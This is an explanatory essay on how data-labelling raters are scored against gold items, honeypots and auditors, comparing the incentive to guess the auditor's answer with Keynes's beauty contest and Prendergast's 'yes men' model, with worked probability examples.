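# Gold questions, reviewer audits and the incentive for raters to guess the auditor's answer

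## How raters are scored, and the comparison with Keynes's beauty contest

A rater is a person paid to label data or judge the outputs of computer systems. Raters decide whether a search result answers a query, whether a post breaks a platform's rules, or which of two chatbot replies is better, and companies use their answers to test products and train AI models. Employers cannot check all of this work, so they usually check a small part of it and give each rater a quality score, which is the share of checked answers that match an answer key or a reviewer's judgement. A rater who matches on 46 of 50 checked answers has a score of 92%.

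Scoring raters against an answer key exposes people who label without reading, and it helps hold thousands of strangers to one policy. But the score measures agreement with whoever wrote the key, so a rater who wants to keep the job can sometimes do better by predicting that person's answers than by reporting what seems true. The economist John Maynard Keynes described a similar incentive among stock market investors in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), comparing them to entrants in a newspaper beauty contest.

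### What raters do, and why employers check them

About 16,000 people were rating Google's search results in late 2023, according to Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023). Outside vendors employ them. In one kind of task, raters compare two sets of results for the same search, one with a proposed change to the ranking system and one without, and say which is better and why. In another, they grade a single result by how well it meets the searcher's need. For example, a result about the city of Batman in Turkey fails for someone who types "batman" in Anaheim, California, because almost nobody searching from there wants the city. A 2025 revision of the guidelines added examples for AI Overviews, Google's AI-written answers to searches, but did not change the guidance itself, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines* (2025).

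Content moderators check users' posts for violations of a platform's rules, such as violence, hate speech and misinformation. Raters who work on chatbots read a prompt and the replies to it, then choose between the replies or criticise them. Developers can use those choices to train a reward model, which scores AI outputs to help train another model. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Some projects for OpenAI include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox (2026) describes in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

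An employer who had an expert redo every task would have little reason to pay the rater. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about research that recruits large online crowds, where cost and scale limit how much an expert can inspect. Employers can't simply trust every rater either. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about either choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

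Honest raters also have reasons to hurry. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers, whose median wage was $15 an hour. More than half of those who had to meet a target time per task thought it was often too short to do the task accurately.

### Gold items, honeypots, audits and agreement

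A gold item is a task whose answer the employer has fixed in advance and uses to score raters. In a sample job from *Quality Management*, a guide by the data-labelling company Appen, raters read tweets about American Airlines, judge the author's feeling and note whether the tweet mentions an airport code. The job's owner has already written answers, with reasons, for some of the tweets. Appen compares the rater's answers on these tweets with the owner's, and a mismatch lowers the rater's "accuracy". Raters first pass a quiz made up entirely of gold items. After that, each page of five to ten tasks contains one gold item.

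A honeypot is a gold item hidden among ordinary tasks so that raters don't know it is a check. In Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, the employer makes one by switching on a setting called "Hide Answer". This makes it harder for raters to share answers, but they also learn less than they would from an open gold item, which shows them the correct answer and the reason for it. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a paper on image generators and words with two meanings, gave each task a 10% chance of being a honeypot and blocked raters for wrong answers. A rater who did the daily maximum of 200 tasks would have seen about 20 honeypots.

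An audit is a second judgement of finished work by an auditor, usually on a sample. If a moderator leaves up a post that the auditor would have removed, the moderator's score drops. Audits can also examine something other than the answer, such as the rater's reasons for it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences between chatbot replies, asked raters to explain 28% of their choices in writing and then audited the explanations. The researchers removed raters who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in text or seemed to have used AI. Over the whole project, they removed more than 350 raters for failing various checks. An audit of reasons tests whether the rater read and thought about the replies, and in principle it leaves the rater free to prefer either one.

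An employer can measure inter-rater agreement without an answer key by having several raters do the same task independently and counting how often their answers match. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of models that judge whether an AI agent completed a task on a computer, three raters marked each recorded attempt as a success or a failure. All three agreed on 75% of the attempts. Average agreement between two raters was higher, at 83.3%, because with only two labels, one of the three pairs still agrees whenever the raters split.

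Some of that agreement is luck. Krippendorff's alpha, a common correction for this, is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *OSReward* reports a "calibrated" alpha of 0.797. The formula above would give roughly 0.66 if the labels were split about as evenly as in the finished dataset, so comparing alphas between papers requires knowing which version each paper used.

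### What hangs on the score

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the person who posted the task decides whether to approve the work and pay for it. If a job partly fails the standards of Neevo, another platform, Neevo pays for the part that is correct.

Access to work can matter more to a rater than the pay for any one task. If a rater's accuracy falls below the minimum, Appen removes them from the job and replaces their judgements with someone else's. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with grievances. Not every suspension followed from a low score, and some workers never learned why they were suspended.

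Raters can also be dismissed because of an auditor's impression. Contractors who review other contractors' work for OpenAI look for signs that a rater used AI. Their instructions, which Cox obtained, forbid them to tell the rater what made them suspicious.

The pass marks have little basis. Engineers at the medical AI company Qure.ai admit in *How Do You Grade the Graders?* that their thresholds of 85 and 90 are "educated guesses". A rater in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the work required 97% accuracy, but that the written guidance did not cover the range of AI responses that came up. Only 14% of those surveyed found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. When the written standard doesn't cover a case, a rater who needs to pass has good reason to study how the reviewers mark.

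### What a match with the key proves

*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) defines the quality of a task as the extent to which the output meets or exceeds the expectations of the person who ordered it. By that definition, an answer that matches the key is automatically good. The platform Clickworker goes further in *Quality assurance has excluded me from a project. Why?*, telling raters that it writes the test questions itself and "therefore" already knows the correct answer. That inference is safe enough for plain questions, the only kind Clickworker says it uses, but not for a borderline insult or a disputed medical claim.

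A rater's score rises when their answer matches the answer key, even where the key is wrong. Suppose an employer writes 100 gold items, each with two possible answers, and makes a mistake on six of them. A rater who answers every item correctly scores 94%, while one who foresees the employer's mistakes and gives the same wrong answers scores 100%. If the pass mark is 97%, the employer drops the first rater and keeps the second.

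The same key, despite its few errors, still works very well for finding raters who don't read the items. Someone who clicks at random on two-answer items will match about half of the key, mistakes included. Their chance of matching at least 17 out of 20, and so reaching 85%, is about one in 800. But the key doesn't reliably distinguish between raters near the top of the scale, where a handful of wrong entries can decide who stays.

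A rater conforms by giving the answer they expect the auditor to give, even though they believe a different answer is true. On most tasks, raters expect the auditor to agree with them, so the choice doesn't come up. When a rater expects the auditor to disagree, whether they gain by conforming depends on how likely they think each answer is to match the key.

### The newspaper contest

Chapter 12 of the *General Theory* is about how investors form expectations about the distant future. Keynes thought that most professionals hardly tried to do this, and instead used their skill to predict what the market would pay for a share a few months later. He argued that they had good reason to, because it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months.

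In Keynes's beauty contest, a newspaper prints a hundred photographs of faces and asks readers to pick the six prettiest. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A reader who wants to win should therefore pick the faces that the others will like, rather than personal favourites. But the others are reasoning the same way, so the reader has to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes counts this as the third degree of reasoning, and he believed that some people practised "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees". At these levels, a face that nobody likes best can win if everybody expects everybody else to pick it.

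### How far the comparison holds

The contest and the quality score both reward matching other people's judgement. An investor who turns down a share worth 30 because the market will soon value it at 20 is much like a rater who is sure of an answer and equally sure that the key has a different one. Keynes also wrote that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". A former worker for the platform Outlier, an expert in business, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer with no background in the subject had marked down the expert's response. The worker said managers tended to advise doing more good work to raise the average, which was less trouble than an appeal. This is one person's account, but it is what one would expect from a score based on agreement.

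Keynes's contestants, however, are trying to match an average that their own guesses make up, whereas a rater is trying to match an answer that the auditor wrote beforehand and the rater can't change. The rater therefore needs only one step of reasoning, which is to work out what the auditor wrote. Since the auditor was presumably trying to write the right answer, the right answer is usually the best clue. Contestants who reason at the higher degrees have no independent right answer to guide them.

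An answer key can also be wrong, whereas the average choice in Keynes's contest cannot, because it determines who wins. Appen lets raters contest a gold item, but the employer who wrote the key decides whether to change the answer or withdraw the item. If the employer does either, Appen corrects the scores and lets raters who failed because of that item return to work.

Competitors in Keynes's newspaper contest know that every choice counts towards the prize, but raters checked with honeypots cannot tell which tasks are scored. A rater who decides to guess the expected answer therefore has to do so on every task, including the many unscored ones whose labels the employer is paying for.

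Some rating work requires guessing what other people think, so such guessing is not a fault in itself. Google instructs its raters to set their personal opinions aside and represent the people of their locale. A rater from the city of Batman should still fail a page about the city when someone in Anaheim searches for "batman". Google wants raters to predict how the user would judge the page. A score based on an auditor's answer rewards them for predicting the auditor's prediction of the user. This resembles the third degree in Keynes's beauty contest, except that the auditor is not trying to guess the rater's answer in return.

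Scoring becomes circular, as in Keynes's beauty contest, only when auditors are themselves scored by agreement with other auditors. No one then holds a fixed answer, so each auditor does best by giving the answer the others are likely to give. A reading of the policy can survive because everyone expects it, regardless of what its writers meant. Layered audits, such as those at Facebook's moderation contractors, come close to this. But as long as someone at the top is not scored against other auditors, each layer adds another step of guessing without making the scoring circular.

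Employers can also give raters a reason to guess each other's answers, without using auditors, by scoring them against the majority of their fellow raters. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, did this with eight raters per post. After agreement in two batches was well below what the researchers expected, they inspected the work by hand and found several prolific raters who were not reading the posts. They then calculated how often each rater matched the majority of the other seven, and discarded the labels of anyone who did so less than a quarter of the time. The threshold was so low that raters who honestly disagreed with the majority were unlikely to be excluded. However, most of the posts were neither for nor against Brexit, so a rater who always answered "neither" without reading the posts would have passed comfortably.

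The incentive is stronger when raters know the rule in advance. Daniel and colleagues cite Waggoner and Chen, who studied scoring people by whether their outputs agree. They found the method particularly useful for drawing out common knowledge, because people who know they will be compared report what they expect others to report. Under that rule, a rater who notices something the others will miss has a reason not to report it.

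## When guessing the auditor pays better than reporting the truth

When an auditor is usually right, raters have little reason to guess the auditor's answer instead of reporting their own. Guessing raises a rater's score only on tasks where the rater can tell that the auditor is probably wrong. A short calculation shows why, and a small extension shows how some raters can score even higher by not reading the tasks.

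### Tasks with two possible answers

Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, and one of them is correct. The rater's belief is correct with probability c, and the auditor's answer with probability q. Also suppose their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

A rater who reports their belief can match the auditor in two ways. Both may be right, which has probability cq. Or both may be wrong, which has probability (1 − c)(1 − q), and because there is only one wrong answer, they still match. A rater who reports the opposite of their belief matches the auditor when exactly one of the two was right, which has probability c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q. The difference is what the rater gains, in expected matches per task, by being honest:

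[cq + (1 − c)(1 − q)] − [c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q] = (2c − 1)(2q − 1)

If the rater does better than a coin flip, c is above one half and the first factor is positive. The better strategy then depends only on q. Honesty is better if the auditor is more likely to be right than wrong, and conforming is better if the reverse is true.

Honesty can be the rater's best strategy even when the auditor is less accurate than the rater. A rater who is right 95% of the time, facing an auditor who is right only 60% of the time, still gains 18 percentage points by being honest. But q is the rater's estimate of the auditor's accuracy on the task at hand. An auditor who is right on 80% of all tasks may be right on only 40% of some recognisable kind. A rater who can't recognise that kind has to go by the average, and does best by reporting the truth on every task.

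A rater's own confidence affects how much they gain by conforming, but not whether they gain. When q is 0.4, a rater who is 95% sure gains 18 points by conforming, while one who is 55% sure gains only two, so the temptation is strongest for the raters who know most about the task.

Real errors are rarely independent. A confusing question may lead both people to the same wrong answer, and then an honest rater matches the auditor more often than the formula predicts. (When many raters share an error, the labels also become less accurate, whatever happens to the scores.) Even when errors aren't independent or there are more than two possible answers, a rater who cares only about the score should use everything they know to pick the answer the auditor most likely gave. Usually that is the answer the rater believes is correct.

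### A rater who fails by being right

Suppose a rater is right on 95% of tasks. On 80% of the tasks, the auditor is also good, with q = 0.9. On the other 20%, one reply is long, confident and wrong, and it fools the auditor more often than not, so q = 0.4. The rater has learned to spot these tasks.

An honest rater matches the auditor 86% of the time on the ordinary tasks (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) and 41% of the time on the misleading ones (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6). Overall, the honest rater scores 77% (0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 41%) and labels 95% of the tasks correctly.

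A conforming rater answers the ordinary tasks as the honest rater does but reports the opposite of their belief on the misleading ones, and matches the auditor on 59% of those. The overall score rises to 80.6%, but accuracy falls to 77% because the rater now gets 95% of the misleading tasks wrong. If the pass mark is 80%, the employer can expect to keep the conforming rater and drop the honest one.

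The conforming rater has given up 18 points of accuracy for 3.6 points of score, or five correct labels for every extra match. This ratio depends only on the auditor and equals 1/(1 − 2q), where q is the auditor's chance of being right on the long replies. If those replies fooled the auditor 90% of the time, the rater would lose only 1.25 correct labels per extra match. The rater loses the most correct labels per extra match when the auditor is wrong only slightly more often than right, because each falsified answer then makes a match only slightly more likely.

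Over 50 checked answers, luck hides some of the difference between the raters. The honest rater has about a 38% chance of scoring at least 80%, and the conforming rater about 63%. Checking more answers makes the score less fair here, although it normally makes it fairer. Over 1,000 checks, the honest rater's chance drops to about 1%, while the conforming rater's rises to about 70%.

A lower pass mark would reduce the incentive to guess the auditor's answer. At 70%, the honest rater passes a 50-answer check 91% of the time, and so has much less to gain from guessing if they only want to stay on the project. The employer would still catch nearly everyone who clicks at random, since they pass about once in 300 tries. A bonus that rises with every match would restore the incentive to guess.

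The scoring can favour wrong answers even if every rater reports exactly what they think. Some raters honestly prefer long, confident replies, so they will often agree with the auditor on the misleading tasks. A pass mark that keeps these raters and drops those who resist such replies shifts the rater pool towards people who fall for them.

### Saving effort

Conforming in the example takes some skill, because the rater has to work out the right answer and then decide whether to report it. A rater can exploit the score less noticeably by answering from a cue that is quick to see, without working out the right answer at all.

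*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) models this choice for students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully gives a useful signal of its quality but takes effort. A glance takes almost no effort and shows the length, the formatting and roughly how many grammatical errors there are. In the simplest version of the model, the glance reveals nothing about quality, but every student sees the same thing, so they can coordinate on it if their reward depends only on matching one another.

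When an auditor does the checking, careful reading is worth the effort only if

(chance of a check) × (value of a match) × (increase in the chance of matching) > (cost of reading carefully)

Suppose careful reading takes an extra five minutes, worth $1.25 to a rater who could earn $15 an hour elsewhere, and one task in ten is a check. If the rater would otherwise flip a coin, reading might raise the chance of matching the auditor from 50% to 77%, and a match has to be worth about $46 to justify the time. If the rater could instead use a cue that matches the auditor 74% of the time, reading adds three points, and a match has to be worth about $417. A match can be worth more than a few cents when failing means losing the job, but a rater comfortably above the pass mark will not value one more match at hundreds of dollars.

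Sometimes no reward is large enough. In the earlier example, long replies mislead the auditor. If the longer reply is better on every ordinary task and worse on every misleading one, a rater who always picks the longer reply matches the auditor on 90% of the ordinary tasks and 60% of the misleading ones.

| What the rater does | Quality score | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully and reports honestly | 77% | 95% |
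| Reads carefully and conforms on misleading tasks | 80.6% | 77% |
| Always picks the longer reply | 84% | 80% |

The rater who reads nothing scores higher than the other two, and even labels more tasks correctly than the careful conformer, who sometimes misreads. Reading can't improve this rater's score, because the auditor would still be more likely to choose the longer reply whatever the rater found, so a larger bonus would only pay the rater more for not reading.

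Gao and colleagues propose a remedy in which trusted graders, such as teaching assistants, mark a random share of the essays. A student who grades one of those essays earns a reward for agreeing with the trusted grader, and a student who grades any other essay receives a fixed amount. Gao and colleagues report that such a system worked well over three years in a large class. They show that it can make careful, honest grading a student's best choice no matter what the other students do, provided the trusted graders are unbiased. The trusted graders may still be noisy, since a teaching assistant's random errors don't harm the incentive. A tendency to give long essays high marks does harm it, because students can then earn the same rewards by looking at the length.

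An employer who knows that the auditor favors longer replies can check whether raters are exploiting this by including gold questions on which the shorter reply is clearly better. A rater who always picks the longer reply would be marked wrong on these, provided that whoever writes the answer key doesn't share the auditor's bias.

### Marks on a scale

Many tasks ask for a rating, say from 1 to 7, instead of a choice between two answers. Scoring raters on how close they come to the auditor's rating then leads them to move their ratings towards the middle of the scale, or towards wherever the auditor's ratings usually fall.

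The formal argument comes from research on office managers. In the model that Prendergast and Topel (1996) set out in *Favoritism in Organizations*, a supervisor reports on a worker's performance, and the firm compares the report with its own imperfect observation of the same worker. The supervisor's pay falls with the square of the difference. To lose as little as possible, the supervisor reports their best guess of what the firm saw:

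report = w × (what the supervisor saw) + (1 − w) × (the performance everyone expects)

The weight w is the share of the variation in the supervisor's observations that comes from real differences between workers rather than the supervisor's errors. If the workers hardly differ, w is close to zero, and the supervisor repeats the expected figure. Prendergast and Topel note that the same incentive arises wherever someone checks a report against another person's observation, which includes an audit of a rater's answers.

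Suppose a rater thinks a reply deserves a 2 on a scale where the usual mark is 5. If half of the variation in the rater's readings is error, w is one half and the best report is 3.5. Reporting 3.5 can be honest, because a rater who knows how much of the variation is error should also think the reply is probably better than it looked. If the auditor is unbiased, the best guess of the auditor's mark is also the best guess of the reply's quality.

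The loss comes when the employer averages several raters. Five independent readings of 2 are much stronger evidence than one, and would justify an estimate of 2.5. But if each rater allows for their own error, all five will report 3.5, and the average will also be 3.5. The employer can undo this only by knowing how far each rater adjusted their reading.

An auditor who dislikes extreme marks makes the problem worse. If this auditor moves only half as far from 5 as the quality of the reply warrants, the rater's best report becomes 4.25, which is no longer anyone's honest estimate of the quality. Rules that accept near misses can also discourage extreme marks. If a mark within one point of the auditor's counts as a match on a seven-point scale, a rater who gives a 1 or a 7 can match only two marks, while any mark in between can match three.

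Scoring by closeness does restrain favouritism in this model. Prendergast and Topel's supervisors want to raise the pay of the workers they like more. The extra credit they give a favourite is proportional to how much they like the worker and how much the report affects the worker's wage, and inversely proportional to the penalty for departing from the firm's observation. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the extra credit. A larger penalty can also push supervisors to observe more carefully, which makes their reports more accurate and gives them less reason to fall back on the expected figure. An employer worried about raters who mark by personal taste has the same reasons to compare their marks with someone else's. But Prendergast and Topel (1993), in an earlier working paper also called *Favoritism in Organizations*, warned that monitoring supervisors' decisions directly can create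 "yes men".

### A theory of yes men

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) examines why workers tell their bosses what they want to hear. It derives this behaviour from a firm's reasonable wish to make people work hard, rather than from the more familiar explanations of vanity and fear.

The economics blog post *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, describes the set-up. A boss wants to know some number, such as the best setting for a design. A worker can study the problem to estimate it, and harder work makes the estimate more accurate. The boss has a rougher estimate of their own. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so the boss can reward accuracy only by paying more when the worker's report is close to the boss's estimate.

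This works at first. If the worker knows nothing about the boss's opinion, the worker's own estimate is also the best guess of what the boss thinks, because the boss is as likely to be too high as too low. The worker studies hard, because a better estimate of the truth tends to be closer to the boss's, and then reports that estimate honestly.

The trouble starts when the worker picks up a hint about the boss's view. The best guess of the boss's estimate is now a blend of what the worker found and what the hint suggests, and the blend is what the worker reports. With bell-shaped errors and no earlier knowledge of the true number, the share of the blend that comes from the hint is

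(a + b) / (a + b + h)

where a and b are the average squared errors of the worker's and the boss's estimates, and h is the average squared error of the hint as a guide to the boss's estimate. A precise hint makes h small and takes over the report. A better-informed worker, with a smaller a, leans on the hint a little less.

For example, suppose a = 1, b = 4 and h = 5, so that half of the report comes from the hint. A worker who finds 12 and gathers that the boss believes about 8 reports 10. The boss can't distinguish this report from that of a worker who found 10 and gathered that the boss believed 10.

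A shrewd boss can partly undo the blending by subtracting their own estimate's share from the report, which leaves the worker's finding plus the error in the hint. If the worker had reported honestly, the boss could have combined the two estimates into one with an average squared error of 0.8. With the blended report, the lowest error the boss can achieve is 2.4. That is still better than the error of 4 from ignoring the worker, but much of the benefit of the worker's effort is lost.

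Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers report honestly. A worker on a flat wage gains nothing by agreeing with the boss, but also has no financial reason to work hard. Suppose the worker therefore studies the problem less carefully, and the average squared error of their estimate rises from 1 to 3. Because they report it honestly, the boss's combined estimate has an average squared error of about 1.7, compared with 2.4 when the worker was a harder-working yes man. The flat wage gives the boss a better estimate as long as the worker's error stays below 6.

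Prendergast also expects yes men to make firms more centralised. One reason may be that a yes man's report gives the boss less new information, so the boss relies more on their own estimate. In the example above, the boss's estimate gets 20% of the weight in the final decision when the worker is honest and 60% when the worker is a yes man.

The model closely fits a rater whose quality score rewards answers close to the auditor's. Its weakest assumption for labelling is that the worker knows more than the boss. That is plausible when a generalist reviews a specialist's work, doubtful when a new moderator faces an experienced auditor, and false when the employer wants its own policy applied. If a platform decides that a certain gesture counts as a threat, the auditor's view of the gesture may be the right answer, and a rater who works hard to discover it is doing the job.

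### Replies to Prendergast

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) argue in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that firms don't have to choose between effort and honesty. They show that a well-designed "integrity contract" can lead the worker both to work hard and to report truthfully. The firm then does as well as it would if it could observe everything the worker did and knew.

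A simple arrangement shows how this is possible. The boss asks the worker for two numbers, the worker's own finding and the worker's impression of what the boss thinks. The boss then calculates the blend and pays more the closer it is to the boss's own estimate. The blend is already the best guess available, so the worker can't raise their expected pay by lying. The worker has the same incentive to study as before, but the boss now sees the 12 and the 8 separately and can use the 12.

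A labelling company could similarly ask raters for two answers to each check, the one they believe and the one they expect the auditor to give, and score only the second. In the earlier example, the careful rater would keep the score of 80.6% and the employer would receive labels that were 95% correct.

The two-number contract restores honesty more easily than effort. A rater who predicts the auditor's answer from the length of a reply can still do that and make up the other answer. The contract also assumes that the boss knows how accurate everyone's information is, which an employer with thousands of raters and changing tasks can only estimate. Still, Ewerhart and Schmitz show that the problem comes from a particular way of paying people, so employers who check work against an imperfect auditor don't necessarily end up with yes men.

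*Why Yes Men* raises a different objection, that the model predicts secretive bosses. A boss who reveals an opinion before the worker has studied the problem destroys the incentive to study it, so bosses should hide their views until the last moment. Real bosses with yes men tend to do the opposite. Overcoming Bias suggests that they do so because their own bosses will judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Labelling companies behave partly as the model predicts, since they use honeypots. They also publish long guidelines and explain the answers to open gold items, but they have a better reason than those bosses do, because raters can't apply a policy they haven't been told.

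Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, argues that competition solves the problem in private firms, because those that rely on yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. Block sees the real danger in government. That may be true where a bad decision soon shows up in the accounts, but the buyer of a million labels has more trouble noticing the loss. If the buyer judges the labels by comparing a sample with the same auditor's answers, the conforming rater's work looks better than the honest rater's, and the market rewards the supplier whose raters conform.

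Disagreeing can also be rewarded. Kim and Ryu point out in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that when only the worker knows how good their information is, defying an instruction can make the worker look talented. A confident specialist might argue with a reviewer for that reason. But this incentive requires someone who is forming an opinion of the worker, and a score that only counts matches with the auditor's answers gives no credit for an impressive objection.

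### Do people conform when it pays?

In an experiment for *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (2012), Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval put participants into groups of one manager and three workers. Everyone first gave opinions on four topics concerning artistic taste and public policy. The workers then did a task, and the manager could look at their performance and opinions before choosing which one of them would receive a higher payment. In one version, workers could revise their opinions after learning the manager's, and a majority did.

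Some people change their minds because they like to agree. To measure this, Robin and colleagues ran a version in which chance decided who got the higher payment, so agreeing with the manager could not help workers get it. Workers still conformed, but less, which implies most of the conformity in the main version was strategic. Workers conformed more if they had done badly at the task and less if they felt strongly about their opinion. Charging people to change their opinion also reduced conformity.

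The strategy made sense because a significant share of managers rewarded agreement. Managers did this less when they knew workers could have changed their opinions to please them. Paying managers according to their workers' output made them give more weight to performance, but they still rewarded agreement.

The experiment supports the claim that people will shift their answers towards an evaluator's known view when money depends on it. It doesn't test Prendergast's model, because the opinions had no correct answers and no bearing on the work. The workers were also told the manager's view, whereas a rater usually has to infer the auditor's. Some raters may find it harder to mislabel a medical image than to change their stated taste in painting.

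A later paper, *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations* (Rusinowska and Vergopoulos, 2016), models this kind of flattery. The worker's stated opinion is again a weighted average, this time of the worker's real opinion and the manager's. The manager's opinion gets more weight when the manager's report has a large effect on the worker's pay, and less when the firm heavily penalises the manager for reports that depart from the firm's own observations. So checking the auditors can reduce conformity among the people they audit. Workers who conform also put in less effort in the model, but this follows fairly directly from the assumption that pretending to hold an opinion makes work more burdensome.

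### What raters learn from failed checks

Feedback usually gives a rater the hint that Prendergast's worker needs. When a platform tells raters that they failed a check and shows them the expected answer, it corrects their mistakes, but it can't easily do that without also revealing how the auditor thinks.

Which of the two a rater mostly gets depends on how accurate the rater already is. The auditor in the earlier example is right on 90% of ordinary tasks and 40% of misleading ones. A new rater who is right 70% of the time on both kinds will fail about 19 checks out of 50. The rater really was wrong in about 12 of those, so most of the feedback is useful training. An experienced rater who is right 95% of the time will fail 11 or 12 checks out of 50 but will have been wrong in only two, so most of the corrections will be mistakes.

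The experienced rater will also notice that about half of the failures come from the fifth of the tasks with a long, misleading reply. Learning from the results alone that the auditor is wrong on most of those tasks, rather than about half, takes longer. Telling a 41% match rate from 50% with reasonable confidence requires about 120 checks on such tasks, which is about a month's work if the rater does 200 tasks a day and one in ten is a check. With written explanations, the rater can learn what to look for in an afternoon, for example if a reviewer fails two answers and writes both times that the other reply was "more thorough".

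In Prendergast's model, this kind of feedback makes the hint more precise. If h falls from 5 to 1 in the earlier example, five-sixths of the worker's report comes from the hint, and the boss's final estimate has an average squared error of about 3.5, only slightly better than the 4 the boss would have alone. That calculation leaves out anything the worker learns about the problem itself, which may be the larger effect for a beginner. An employer could therefore explain failed checks freely to new raters and more sparingly to experienced ones. The employer could also treat a run of failures by a previously reliable rater as a reason to re-examine the answer key.

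## Gold items: how they are written, chosen and scored

The answer key usually comes from whoever ordered the work. On Appen, the job's owner picks the gold items from the job's data. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 gold items per job. A rater sees each gold item only once and, by default, must stop working when none are left. If a job has 60 gold items, with ten in the entry quiz and one among the ten tasks on each later page, a rater can do 450 ordinary tasks.

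Writing that many items takes time, and many projects skip such checks or don't mention them. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers use people to evaluate long machine-written texts, found that only 6% of papers reported attention checks or other steps to filter out bad data.

### Writing the answer key

Small choices in the answer key change what a score means. Appen lets the owner accept more than one answer, so a rater who calls a tweet "Slightly Positive" and one who calls it "Highly Positive" can both pass. Items with several questions are harder to pass, because one wrong answer fails the whole item. A rater who matches the key on 95% of individual questions will pass only 77% of five-question items. Appen therefore suggests that owners of long forms fill in the key for only some of the questions, and vary which ones.

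Raters can pass gold questions without reading them if one answer is usually correct, as "neither" was in the study of posts about Brexit. Appen advises using equal numbers of each answer, and an experiment by Le and colleagues on training questions also supported an even mix.

A program can produce gold items more cheaply by planting errors in good data, a method that Oleson and colleagues (2011) called programmatic gold. Suppose raters check whether a web address belongs to a given shop. The employer takes a shop whose address is known to be right and swaps in another shop's address, which changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no". The employer can make thousands of such items from one verified list and can plant the kinds of error that raters most often miss. Oleson's results suggest that employers can use more gold per task this way without raising costs, according to *The Challenge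 of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021). But the method only works for errors that a program can plant reliably. An employer couldn't, for example, write a rule that makes a chatbot's reply slightly condescending and be sure that the result is worse.

### Easy items and hard items

Appen wants gold items to be hard enough to test a rater but easy enough for anyone who follows the instructions. These aims conflict when some of the ordinary tasks are difficult.

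Easy items are very good at catching carelessness. Suppose a job has ten gold items with two possible answers each, a pass mark of eight, and questions that a careful rater gets right 98% of the time. The careful rater fails less than once in a thousand tries, while someone who flips a coin passes about 5% of the time. Giving a rater the same item twice can also expose coin-flipping, and it doesn't require an answer key. But an expert and a careful beginner will both score about 98% on easy items, so the employer can't tell from their scores which of them to trust with a difficult case.

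Hard items can separate experts from beginners, but it takes more of them when the key contains errors. Suppose an expert is right on 85% of hard items and a beginner on 60%. With a perfect key, an employer needs about 30 items to tell them apart with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other. If the key is right on only 80% of the items, and its errors are independent of the raters' errors, the expert matches it 71% of the time and the beginner 56%. The employer then needs almost 110 items for the same confidence.

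More items won't help if the key's errors follow a pattern, such as the preference for long replies in the earlier example. The key-writer's opinion influences the answer most on close calls, which are also the items the employer most wants to test.

Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, deals with part of this problem by treating attention and understanding separately. Its rules, set out in *Why do you need checks in your study?*, allow researchers to reject someone's work for failing attention checks, but not if the person could justify the "wrong" answer. In studies of five minutes or longer, the person must fail at least two checks before a researcher can reject their work. If an attentive person fails 5% of checks, and the failures are independent, requiring failure on both of two checks rather than on a single check cuts wrongful rejections from one in 20 to one in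 400. Comprehension checks come at the start of the study, allow a second try and can never justify a rejection.

An employer of raters could likewise dismiss people only for errors on easy items and use hard ones for training and discussion. It would also help to have several people answer each hard item independently before it goes into the answer key.

### When a model's certainty decides what counts as gold

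Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue for easy gold items that have a certain answer and look like the ordinary tasks. If people split evenly over which of two replies is better, a thoughtful rater and one who flips a coin will both match the key about half the time, so the item can't distinguish them.

The employer uses a reward model to cheaply find items where one reply is clearly preferred. The model scores both replies, and the difference between the scores gives a probability that people will prefer the first one. The further that probability is from one half, the more certain the prediction. The employer ranks the items by this certainty and takes the top few dozen, perhaps after human experts review them.

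Reward models tend to be more accurate when they are more certain. On most of the six datasets that Liu, Cai and colleagues tried, the reward model predicted more than 90% of the recorded preferences among the tenth of items it was most certain about. In one of the six, though, the recorded preferences came from GPT-4, so that result shows agreement between two models. *CAMEL* (2026), a method for training reward models, found the same pattern with a different measure of confidence, and most of its errors were on comparisons where the model was unsure.

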